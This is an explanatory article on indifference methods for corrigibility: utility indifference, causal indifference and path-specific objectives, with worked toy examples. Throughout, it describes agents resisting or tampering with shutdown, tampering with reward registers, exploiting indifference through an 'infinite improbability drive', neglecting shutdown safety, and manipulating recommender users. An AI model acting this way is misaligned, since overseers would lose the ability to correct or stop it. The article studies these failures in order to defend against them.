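# Protected variables that fail to track what matters: proxies, substitutes and ontology shifts

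## What it means to protect a variable by making an agent indifferent to it

Indifference methods are AI safety techniques that leave an agent with nothing to gain by changing a chosen feature of the world, such as its own shutdown button or the computer memory that stores its reward. This feature is called the protected variable. Designers choose it to protect an underlying concern, such as people's ability to switch the agent off. An agent can be perfectly indifferent to the protected variable and still harm the underlying concern.

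The methods address an old worry that an agent may have a reason to resist being switched off, because staying on helps it pursue almost any goal. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which describes a way to test how AI models respond to shutdown requests mid-task, cites experiments from the same year in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their work.

### Agents, utilities and diagrams

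An agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to turn out. Its utility is the score it gives to outcomes. It predicts the outcomes of its actions using a world model, its learned representation of how the world works. A variable is any feature of the world that can take different values, such as the position of a switch, the number of parcels in a van, or a voter's opinion.

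A hypothetical agent runs parcel deliveries for a company, and its utility is the total reward it collects. The reward for each parcel is a number stored in one memory location, the reward register. Human operators decide what that number should be, raising it when they want more deliveries and lowering it when they want fewer. The company wants the agent to collect more reward only by doing more of what the operators want. But the agent can also collect more by writing a larger number into the register, which takes less effort than delivering parcels.

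Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of behaviour in a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area, and its user wants only the diamonds. One tile holds the reward for a rock and another holds the reward for a diamond. Each reward flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both tiles to +1 and then push both rocks and diamonds to the goal area.

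Researchers draw such situations as causal influence diagrams. A square node stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for its utility, and circles for the other variables. An arrow means the first variable may causally influence the second, and the arrows never form a loop. In the delivery example, one chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the parcels delivered to its utility, and another runs from the decision through the register to the utility. An arrow also goes from the operators to the register.

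Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has over a variable when influencing that variable is a means to higher utility. The definition works by a hypothetical change. Suppose the agent makes its best decision. Now give one variable, X, the value it would have had under some other decision d, and let the best decision act on everything else as before. If the expected utility changes, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols,

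$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

where $U_{X_d}$ is the utility with X set as d would have set it. The inequality has to hold for every optimal policy, given what the agent has observed.

The diagram alone is enough to tell whether an instrumental control incentive on X is possible. It is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through X, to the utility. The register lies on such a chain, and so do the parcels, where the incentive is welcome. The weather does not, however much it affects deliveries, because no arrow leads to it from anything the agent does. An arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, so finding a chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists, but finding none rules it out.

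An agent is indifferent to a variable when it gains nothing, by its own objective, from changing it. To make the delivery agent indifferent to the register, its designers change the objective so that effects passing through the register no longer count toward the agent's score. The agent then scores every plan as though the register will hold some baseline number, whatever the plan would do to it. Parcels still count toward the score, so the agent still has a reason to deliver them.

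### No incentive, a penalty, or no effect

Making an agent indifferent to a variable is easy to confuse with penalising the agent for changing the variable, or with requiring that the agent have no effect on it at all.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a toy example that distinguishes a penalty from a missing incentive. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river, and the agent can get through only by barging the person into the water. An ordinary agent takes the short way. A penalty of 11 for barging would reduce the short way's total to −1 and make the long way the better choice.

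Farquhar and colleagues keep the reward unchanged and train the agent on a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the protected variable, here the person's position. The agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path. Under that assumption, barging would not clear the short way, so the agent goes the long way. The objective removes the agent's incentive to put the person in the river but does not penalize the person being there, so if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way and collects its reward of 10.

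A penalty works differently, as Carey (2024) explains in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. If departures from a reference value reduce the agent's utility, the variable lies on a chain from decision to utility, and the agent has an instrumental control incentive to hold it near that value. Suppose the delivery agent loses utility whenever the register holds anything except 5. If the operators decide to lower the number to 3, the agent has a reason to stop them.

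Designers sometimes want an agent to defend a variable. Carey compares two worries about a content recommender. If the worry is that the system will manipulate its users, removing its incentive to do so fits better, since users' tastes can then keep changing as they discover new interests. A penalty can instead make the system counteract outside influence, such as political content creators drawing users into extremism, if the designers have a clear idea of where users' views should not go.

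Requiring an agent to have no effect on a variable constrains the results of its actions, whatever its reasons for them. One requirement in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, is that the agent's policy leave the predicted probability of a successful shutdown unchanged. This is a natural requirement for a shutdown button, but it is too strict for the register. The operators adjust the number according to how deliveries are going, so an agent that does its job where they can see it will influence what they write.

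Indifference allows harmful influence as well as this ordinary influence. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raised this objection to the causal-diagram approach in *Counterfactual control incentives*. In the discussion that followed, the researchers who introduced the concept agreed that the lack of a control incentive does not make a variable safe from the agent. They had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to mark this difference.

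### Why designers settle for indifference

A penalty requires someone to state which value the variable should have, or at least which departures from it are bad, and for many variables nobody can. The delivery company cannot say what number the register should hold next spring, because the operators will decide that when the time comes.

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "subtle" when it is hard to specify a reward for it, and "manipulable" when deliberate action on it can easily end badly. They call parts that are both "delicate", and would protect them by removing an agent's incentive to influence them. They give several reasons a part may be subtle. Its possible values may have no acceptable ranking, as with a person's political beliefs, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The law may forbid acting on the reward, since a trading agent rewarded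 for moving a market price would be a market manipulator. Or the designers may want a division of roles, as when judges apply the law as it stands and leave its political consequences to others.

Another problem with the register is that a penalty may be unenforceable. If the penalty for tampering reaches the agent through the same mechanism that sets its reward, an agent that rewrites the mechanism can also remove the penalty.

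Shutdown also poses a problem of balance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself. Both kinds of interference are unwelcome, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a recent attempt to construct goals that accept correction, adopts the requirements from earlier work that an agent neither prevent nor cause the button press. A designer who tried to meet them by rewarding shutdown would have to get the amount exactly right in every situation. Indifference aims for the balance directly, so no one has to work out how much a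 shutdown is worth.

### The person with the detonator

Armstrong (2010) gave an early statement of the idea in *Utility indifference*. He imagines an AI whose motivations nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow the AI up at the slightest hint that it is turning against humanity. The AI could still misbehave, but it would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong thought this would be a slight extra difficulty for a superintelligent system.

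Now suppose the AI values its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection. Seizing the detonator then brings no benefit and gives the plan one more way to fail. If the AI defects, it will most likely leave the explosives working, so the person can still set them off.

The proposal is for cases where the AI's utility function is too complicated to follow. It adds a correction that makes two outcomes of a chosen event equally valuable to the AI, whatever else the AI values. Setting the utility of destruction equal to the utility of defection would give the same result, but designers would need to know the utility of defection. If they knew it, they would instead set it to zero or minus infinity, and would not need explosives.

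The choice of variable matters. In the thought experiment, the AI is indifferent to the explosion itself, so it gains nothing by targeting the explosives, the detonator or the person. An AI indifferent only to the position of the detonator's switch would still gain by cutting the wire.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, working from an idea of Chris Olah's, generalised the proposal. An agent could maximise some quantity while ignoring any effect its action has through one channel chosen by the designers, such as a shutdown button or the source code of a reward program. Farquhar and colleagues later extended this to many time steps and showed that several separate proposals to prevent reward tampering and user manipulation fit the same pattern.

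### When protecting the variable protects the concern

Let V be the protected variable and C the underlying concern. An agent's indifference to V keeps C safe from the agent only under these conditions:

- V does not move in a harmful way as a side effect of things the agent does for other reasons.
- No variable correlated with V does V's work in the agent's predictions.
- No other route leads from the agent's actions to the same harm to C.
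- V in the agent's world model refers to what the designers meant by it, both at the start and after the agent or the world has changed.

Each condition can fail separately, with the indifference working as designed.

Suppose the delivery agent installs a faster route-planning program, and the installation accidentally overwrites the register. The agent neither gains nor loses from the new number, so it had no reason to check. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable "stable" if unmotivated action is unlikely to harm it. They compare such variables to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots, but not through fumbling. One bad case shows that a variable is unstable, but proving that a variable is stable remains an open problem.

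A correlated variable causes a different problem. Suppose a screen in the operators' office displays the number in the register. The two have always agreed, and the agent has learned to predict its reward from the screen. Its designers hold the register at the baseline in every calculation, but the agent's predictions don't use the register. Writing a huge number into it still looks like a good plan to the agent, because that number will appear on the screen. The screen is a proxy, a variable that carries much of the same information as the protected one. Armstrong and Gorman argue that an agent with access to a proxy can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected variable.

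The agent may instead leave both the register and the screen alone and scan the same parcel a thousand times. The reward per parcel is still what the operators set, but the count is false. This is a substitute, a different causal route to the same harm. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues treat interference with the reward function and interference with the information it receives as two problems that require different design principles to prevent.

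The last condition is that the protected variable must mean the same thing in the agent's world model as it does to the designers. The designers have a particular memory location in mind, but a learned world model need not contain a variable for it. It might have a single variable for "receiving high reward" that combines the number, the count and the operators' approval. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* finds that an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes can never tell a message from the thing the message is about. People send a large reward to signal that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

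A variable that correctly matches what it was chosen to represent can stop matching it later. For example, the company might move its reward system to a new server and leave the old machine running. The agent would remain indifferent to a memory location that no longer determines anything, and its objective would not make it indifferent to the new one.

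## How an agent can be built to ignore a variable, and what that guarantees

Designers can make an agent ignore a variable by changing how it scores its plans. Utility indifference compensates the agent for whatever it loses when a chosen event happens. The Taylor–Olah objective computes the variable from one copy of the agent's behaviour and the outcome from another copy. A path-specific objective holds the variable at a value that the agent's action cannot affect. Each method removes a motive for interfering with the variable but has some odd effects on the agent's other decisions.

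### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Suppose the delivery agent has a shutdown button as well as its reward register. It expects 10 units of utility if it keeps working and 2 if the operators press the button, so it has a reason to stop them from pressing it. A fixed bonus of 8 for a press would make the two outcomes equal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that this bonus becomes too small if the agent later wins the lottery and can expect more from staying on. The paper replaces the fixed bonus with a term that depends on the action the agent is considering.

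In their model the agent takes an action $a_1$, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a final action. $U_N$ is its normal utility and $U_S$ is a utility function that rewards a proper shutdown. The agent maximises

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

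The first term of $f$ gives the agent what it would have expected with the button unpressed, and the second term subtracts what it expects from the shutdown itself. For the delivery agent, $f$ is 10 − 2 = 8, so it expects 10 either way. If jamming the button took away 1 unit of normal work, the agent would expect 9 with the button unpressed, $f$ would fall to 7, and a press would also be worth 9. Jamming would therefore leave the agent 1 unit worse off whether or not the button is pressed.

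Soares and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The agent will not give up any normal utility just to change the probability of a press. Once it sees a press, it acts exactly as a $U_S$-maximiser would, because $f$ depends only on the first action, which is already fixed.

The same correction can cover other changes of goal. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is undecided between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that its programmers will answer "cake" if it asks them which to value. Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, but if the agent doesn't ask, it keeps a weight of one half on each value and can get 1.5 by causing three deaths, so it doesn't ask. An indifferent agent would pursue its old utility function until the change and the new one afterwards, and would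 gain nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

However, the compensation also makes up for damage the agent does to its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machinery respond to the shutdown button lowers normal utility by 0.1, and a shutdown that leaves the machinery running is worth −100 under $U_S$ instead of 2. If the agent skips the work, $f$ rises from about 8 to 110, and a button press is still worth 10 to it. If it does the work, it expects only 9.9, so it skips the work however bad the failed shutdown would be.

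Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describes a partial remedy in which an agent that changes goals receives a corrective reward cancelling only a fraction 1 − ε of what it expects from the new goal. With ε at zero, the agent pursues the old goal perfectly until the change, but it is indifferent to deleting itself and handing over to a subagent that pursues the old goal for ever. With ε above zero, it prefers to keep the arrangement working. However, the new goal then affects its behaviour before the change, and for any fixed ε there are pairs of goals for which the agent sacrifices the old one during that time.

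### The infinite improbability drive

The 2015 formula assigns the same value, $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$, whether or not someone presses the button. The agent therefore chooses its first action as though it were certain that nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues show how the agent can exploit this.

A coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The compensating term gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so the agent builds the arm.

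The coin is still fair, but the agent acts as if the arm made heads certain. It could do the same with a lottery ticket by arranging for the button to be pressed unless the ticket wins. Researchers call this exploit an "infinite improbability drive". An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people press the button for it. It would also have a reason to dissuade programmers who planned to shut it down after good news.

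The theorem still holds in these cases. The agent has no incentive to change the overall probability of a press, but it does gain by making the press coincide with bad luck.

Armstrong replied that his original version escapes the exploit. In Armstrong's 2010 proposal, the event is not the press itself but something random, ideally a quantum measurement, that nearly always lets the detonation go ahead. Call the event X, with outcomes 1 and 0. Group together all the possible worlds that share a history up to X, and call those where X comes out as 1 $E_1$ and those where it comes out as 0 $E_0$. The corrected utility of a world ω in $E_1$ is

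$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

where $u$ is the original utility and $U(E)$ is its average over the worlds in $E$. Other worlds keep their original utility. The two groups now have the same average, so the agent doesn't care how likely each outcome is. It cannot make a quantum measurement depend on a lottery ticket, so it has no improbability drive, provided that it really has no influence over X.

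The agent still makes strange decisions. Before the measurement, it judges every plan by its outcome in $E_0$, the rare case in which the explosives fail. Armstrong illustrates this with an agent whose gains and losses don't count if a coin lands heads, so it will bet any amount on tails, at any odds. Soares and colleagues also warn that Armstrong's version leads an agent to take bad gambles.

In his 2017 paper, Armstrong also applies the idea to a button under human control. One hidden quantum event has a tiny chance of pressing the button automatically, and another has a tiny chance of blocking any press. The agent's reward depends only on these two events. If it sees a pressed button, it knows that nothing blocked the press and that the automatic press may have happened, so it switches to the goal for a pressed button. It has no reason to influence the person, because the person cannot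 affect either event. But if the two events are equally likely, an agent that expects a press will devote half its effort to preparing for the unlikely case in which the person tries to press the button and fails.

### Why indifference leads to bad bets

The problem of bad bets extends beyond these formulas. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post, shows that two reasonable conditions on an agent's preferences conflict. The condition for sensible betting requires the agent to prefer the action with higher expected utility when two actions give an event the same probability. The condition for indifference requires the agent to prefer an action that does better both if the event happens and if it doesn't, whatever the action does to the event's probability.

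The proof uses the example of a war between Northland and Southland. An agent can bet on the winner, but its designers want it to be indifferent to who wins. A courier will carry the bet to either country and try to persuade the king there to surrender, so that country has only a 10% chance of winning. He charges a fee of 0.1 for carrying a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
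|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, the agent prefers to bet on Southland, by sensible betting. Sending that bet to Southland instead would save the fee whoever wins, so the agent prefers to send it there, by indifference. But if the courier is going to Southland, the agent prefers to bet on Northland, by sensible betting, and then prefers to send that bet to Northland, by indifference. The agent's preferences are therefore cyclic.

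The 2015 agent satisfies the condition for indifference, so it has to make bad bets. For example, it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely.

A commenter on the proof rejected the betting condition instead. Suppose an AI tasked with raising human intelligence can either do careful research or release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and makes people love the AI. Neither plan is likely to end in a shutdown, so the betting condition favours the virus. The commenter concluded that a solution has to depend on what an action causes, because only the virus prevents the shutdown button from being pressed.

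### Separating the variable from the action

The Taylor–Olah objective uses causes in this way. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, calls the agent's action A, the channel it should ignore B, and the outcome C. B might be the state of the shutdown button. The agent may choose at random between actions, so its behaviour is a probability distribution $d$. The objective scores an alternative distribution $d'$ in three steps:

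1. Draw an action A from $d$ and let it determine B.
2. Draw a separate action A′ from $d'$.
3. Set B to the value from step 1, let A′ produce the outcome C, and record its utility.

The score is the average result:

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; A' \sim d',\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

The symbol $do$ means that the calculation sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. The agent's behaviour $d$ is optimal if no alternative scores higher against it:

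$$d \in \arg\max_{d'} v_d(d')$$

This is a fixed-point condition. The agent's behaviour determines what happens to the button, and must also be the best behaviour given what happens. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a solution exists, although computing one will usually be hard.

Setting B from outside is meant to block the improbability drive. An agent might build an arm that presses the button on tails, but setting the button to "unpressed" does not change how the coin lands, so the arm is useless. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes a similar objective that draws B from a separate, fixed distribution over actions but then conditions on B in the ordinary way. A commenter noticed that the lottery exploit works against it. Another objection was that the fixed distribution may not resemble what the agent does. If it consists of random actions that would never lead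 anyone to press the button, the agent will be confident that nobody will press it and won't check.

Taylor illustrates the objective with an agent that has four actions. Making ten paperclips causes a human to press the button. The utility of each action depends on the button as follows:

| Action | Button unpressed | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 |
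| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down immediately, the button stays unpressed, and it would then do better to make ten paperclips. If it makes ten paperclips, the human presses the button, and it would then do better to shut down. The only solution is to choose each action half the time. The button is then pressed with probability 1/2, and each of these actions scores 5, against 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it.

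So the agent leaves the button alone, but its true utility is always 0. When it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and it has made no paperclips. When it makes ten paperclips, the human presses the button and the paperclips don't count.

Solutions are harder to find when the agent acts more than once. In Taylor's ten-step game, the agent can make one paperclip per step, and a human presses the button once there are eight. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and otherwise the number of steps it spends switched off. Taylor suggested that the agent could make seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, and then shut down, which scores 5 against a 50% chance of a press. This behaviour does not satisfy the fixed-point condition, because the agent can see the button and do better. It could make eight paperclips, then shut down for the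 last two steps if the button is pressed or make two more paperclips if it isn't, which scores 6 against the same 50% chance.

The objective does deal with the heavy machinery. The agent scores its plans with the button set to "pressed" some of the time, so machinery that won't stop lowers the score. With the numbers used earlier, making the machinery respond to the button raises the overall score once the chance of a press exceeds about one in a thousand. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call this kind of objective "causal indifference" and consider it an improvement on utility indifference because it prepares the agent for any instruction and discourages it from building subagents that can't be shut down. They add that it gives the agent no incentive to keep people properly informed.

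Separating the button from the agent's action also prevents the agent from using evidence about whether the button will be pressed. Suppose a fair coin lands where the agent can see it, the agent makes either a paperclip or a staple, and someone then presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth 0. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which earns 2.5 on average. But the objective draws the button's state separately, so the coin carries no information about it. In that calculation, always making a paperclip scores 1.5 and following the coin scores 1.25, so the agent ignores the coin and always makes a paperclip.

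This may be what the designers asked for, since the coin matters only through the button. But people might want an agent that notices they are about to shut it down and starts winding down its work safely. Arbital's article on utility indifference raises the related suspicion that the agent might misbehave because it assigns little or no probability to the real world, where the button is correlated with other events.

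### Testing for an incentive

The graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive on X when no directed path, or chain of arrows, leads from the decision through X to the utility. Everitt and colleagues prove this in two cases. If no directed path runs from the decision to X, the agent's decision doesn't affect X. If no directed path runs from X to the utility, changing X doesn't affect the utility. In either case, the agent can't increase its utility by using its decision to change X.

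Designers can therefore remove an incentive by changing what the agent optimises so that no path leads from its action through the variable to its objective. *MONA* (2025) does this with a training method in which the agent optimises only the immediate reward for each action and an approval score for it. No path leads from the action through later states to either quantity, so the agent has no control incentive on those states. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all of them because it learns to maximise its total reward over time.

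### Holding the variable at a baseline

Farquhar and colleagues remove only the paths that run through the protected variable. They divide the state of the world at each time step into a delicate part Z, which they want to protect, and a robust part S, which the agent may use freely. In the full diagram, arrows lead from the agent's action and from S into the next value of Z. Farquhar and colleagues delete these arrows for the current step and all later ones. They keep the arrows out of Z, so Z still affects rewards and the rest of the world, and its past values still affect its future ones.

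To score an action $a$, the designers choose a default action $\bar a$ and work out what would happen to Z under it. They then calculate the utility of $a$ with Z following that course:

$$U_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

Here π is the policy the agent expects to follow at later steps. The full path-specific objective also subtracts the utility of the default action, but this term is the same for every $a$, so it doesn't affect the choice.

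The delivery agent would lose delivery time by writing 1,000 into its register, and doing so would add nothing to the score. The reduced diagram has no directed path from the action to the register, so by the graphical test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the register. This is the guarantee in Farquhar and colleagues' Proposition 1.

Experiments generally cannot measure this score once an action has effects beyond the next step. The action changes S, which then affects later rewards both directly and by changing Z, and a real trial cannot block the effect through Z while keeping the direct one. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions to estimate the score. Even a poor estimate removes the incentive, as long as the value it uses for Z does not depend on anything the agent's action affects.

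Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the baseline:

| Baseline | Value assumed for the protected variable | For the reward register | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | What it would become if a trusted policy were acting | The number the operators would write if a simple dispatching program ran the deliveries | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State | What a rule predicts from the current state | Today's number plus the usual yearly rise | Knowledge of how the variable tends to change |
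| Fixed | Its current value | Today's number | A variable that changes little |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as heuristics, although all three gave similar results in their simulated content recommender. The choice of baseline affects how well the agent plans. With a fixed baseline, the delivery agent plans next year's work as if the reward per parcel will never change. The state baseline accounts for the usual rise but not for an unusual one. If the designers instead predict Z from what the agent will actually do, they restore the ordinary objective and the incentive returns.

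Several older proposals use one of these baselines. Everitt and colleagues, for example, consider rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original tastes, which amounts to a fixed baseline. The recommender still has an incentive to show appealing posts, but changing the user's tastes no longer increases its reward.

### The barging example in numbers

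The agent that wants an ice cream before it melts has three possible actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

As before, a standard agent barges and takes the short way, while the path-specific agent, whose fixed baseline keeps the person on the path, takes the long way. Farquhar and colleagues also score the agents with the penalty of 11 for barging. The agents can't see this penalty, which represents what the designers care about but left out of the reward.

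They then made the path-specific agent ε-greedy, so that at each step it takes a random action with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes the action it considers best. It occasionally pushes the person into the river by accident. On the next step it sees the person in the river, updates its baseline, and deliberately takes the short way.

| Agent | Average reward | Score under its own objective | Average reward with the hidden penalty |
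|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific, deterministic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, ε-greedy | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The fallible agent earns more reward than the deterministic one because its accidents open the short route. After an accident, it scores 10 − 11 = −1 on the penalised measure. An agent that refused to take advantage of the accident would score 1 − 11 = −10, and the person would still be in the river. Farquhar and colleagues think designers often want an agent to adapt in this way. The agent never plans to push anyone, but the objective gives it no reason to take more care to avoid accidents, or to help the person out afterwards.

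### What the theorem assumes

The proof that a path-specific agent has no incentive to control Z assumes that somebody has already identified Z and drawn the arrows in the diagram. Farquhar and colleagues list this requirement among the obstacles to using their method, since in real settings it is "unclear how to carve up reality". Taylor also expects B to be difficult to define precisely in any practical application.

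Everitt and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They acknowledge that their analysis requires people to know the causal relationships, but note that many of these follow directly from how the designers build the agent and its objective. The delivery company wrote the agent's program, so it knows that the program reads the reward from the register. It knows much less about how the agent's work influences the operators. Everitt and colleagues also say that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams.

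A mistake in the diagram can make the guarantee worthless. Suppose the company forgets that a payroll program also adds to the agent's reward and leaves it out of the diagram. The graphical test will find no path through the program, but the agent can still discover one.

Designers also have to observe at least part of the protected variable to set its baseline. They can read a register, but a user's beliefs are much harder to observe. Designers must also decide which parts of the world to treat as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

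Finally, the agent has to use the variable its designers have in mind. The proofs in Armstrong's 2017 paper assume the agent knows the true model of the world. If the agent's estimate of that model differs, Armstrong says, designers must apply the methods to the estimate. For the delivery agent, that means finding the register in whatever model the agent has learned.

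## How the protected variable changes without any incentive to change it

An agent can change a variable that it has no incentive to change, as when the delivery agent overwrites its reward register by installing a new route planner. A content recommender might gain nothing from changing its users' tastes and still change them a little with every article it shows. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains that a recommender has an incentive to control opinions only if its posts influence opinions and those opinions influence its reward. Designers can change the reward, but they can do little to stop posts from influencing people.

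### Impact incentives

Carey defines an impact incentive to cover this kind of influence. An agent has one on a variable when doing its job as well as possible changes that variable, whether or not the change helps the agent. The definition compares the agent with a baseline policy π′, such as doing nothing. For a variable W, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c, the agent has an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

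$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\right)\right] > c$$

for some setting ε of the chance factors in the model. Here $W^{\pi}$ is the value W takes when the agent follows π.

An impact incentive is possible whenever arrows lead from the decision to both W and the utility, even if W has no effect on the utility. An instrumental control incentive, by contrast, requires a chain of arrows that runs through W to the utility.

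Suppose the new route planner lets the delivery agent deliver 12 parcels an hour instead of 10, and installing it always resets the register from 5 to 0. The agent has a path-specific objective, so it scores each option as though the register will stay at 5. Installing the planner scores 60 an hour and not installing it scores 50. Every optimal policy therefore installs the planner and resets the register. The agent has an impact incentive on the register for any threshold below 5, although resetting it adds nothing to the score.

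Side effects like this one are systematic and can even look deliberate. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, a training method in which a program estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If researchers model the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the future states that produce the reward. If they model only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, its effect on future states is a side effect. The program behaves the same way under both descriptions, so harm classed as a side effect may still be finely tuned to the program's reward.

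### Manipulable and stable variables

A variable is manipulable if deliberate action can easily harm it, and stable if undirected action is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this distinction to the one between security and safety in computing. A program might ask its user to type "Delete my repo" before it erases a code repository. This makes an accident unlikely but doesn't stop an intruder. Requiring a secret password would guard against both accidents and intruders.

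Indifference removes only the motive to interfere deliberately, so the variable also has to be stable. Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for systems that designers can isolate, such as the machinery that computes a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as people's political preferences.

Proving a variable stable would require ruling out a bad result from every ordinary behaviour in every situation the agent might meet, whereas one bad case is enough to prove it unstable. No manipulable variable can pass that test completely, because an agent could have an unrelated reason to carry out any sequence of actions that harms the variable. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree.

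Designers can at least look for harmful changes before they release a system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences. The prediction depends on a model of how users choose what to click, and nobody can check the prediction by observing the preferences directly.

### A recommender with no reason to change its users

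Farquhar and colleagues tested indifference on an unstable variable, using a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The simulation models a news service that tries to predict what its users will click. Showing users a topic always makes them more interested in it. Users who get good recommendations also visit more often, a tendency called loyalty.

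Farquhar and colleagues used 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 copies of the environment. A population of small neural networks made 10 recommendations at each step and earned a reward of 1 for every click. Each network adjusted itself after every step to predict clicks better. Every 10 steps, population-based training replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds.

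The replacement procedure creates the unwanted incentive. A network that makes its users more predictable gets more clicks, so the procedure is more likely to copy it. To remove this incentive, Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that decides which networks survive. The new score counts the clicks a network would get if its users had certain baseline preferences, regardless of how the network has changed their actual preferences. The researchers protected preferences this way but not loyalty, because they considered it acceptable for a service to win loyal users by serving them well.

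| Condition | Preferences assumed in the score | Drift in preferences | Accuracy | Drift in loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | The users' actual preferences | Larger than with any baseline | Similar to the baselines | Similar to the baselines |
| Fixed baseline | The starting preferences | Reduced | No meaningful loss | Little changed |
| State baseline | Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step | Reduced | No meaningful loss | Little changed |
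| Policy baseline | What random recommendations would have produced | Reduced, by marginally the most | No meaningful loss | Little changed |
| Random recommendations | No score, since nothing learns | Some drift remains | No learning | Not reported |

The protection worked as intended and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted under all three baselines. They drifted even when the recommendations were completely random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

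An accurate recommender speeds up the drift in users' preferences because it keeps showing people the same topics. A test with random actions can therefore underestimate the side effects of a competent agent. Farquhar and colleagues measured how far preferences moved from their starting point, but could not say how much of the movement was harmful because they did not know what a good outcome for users' preferences would be.

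Krueger and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their own version. Networks trained without the replacement procedure also changed their users, and at low accuracy they did so more than networks trained with it. The procedure increased this change only in networks that were more than 60% accurate.

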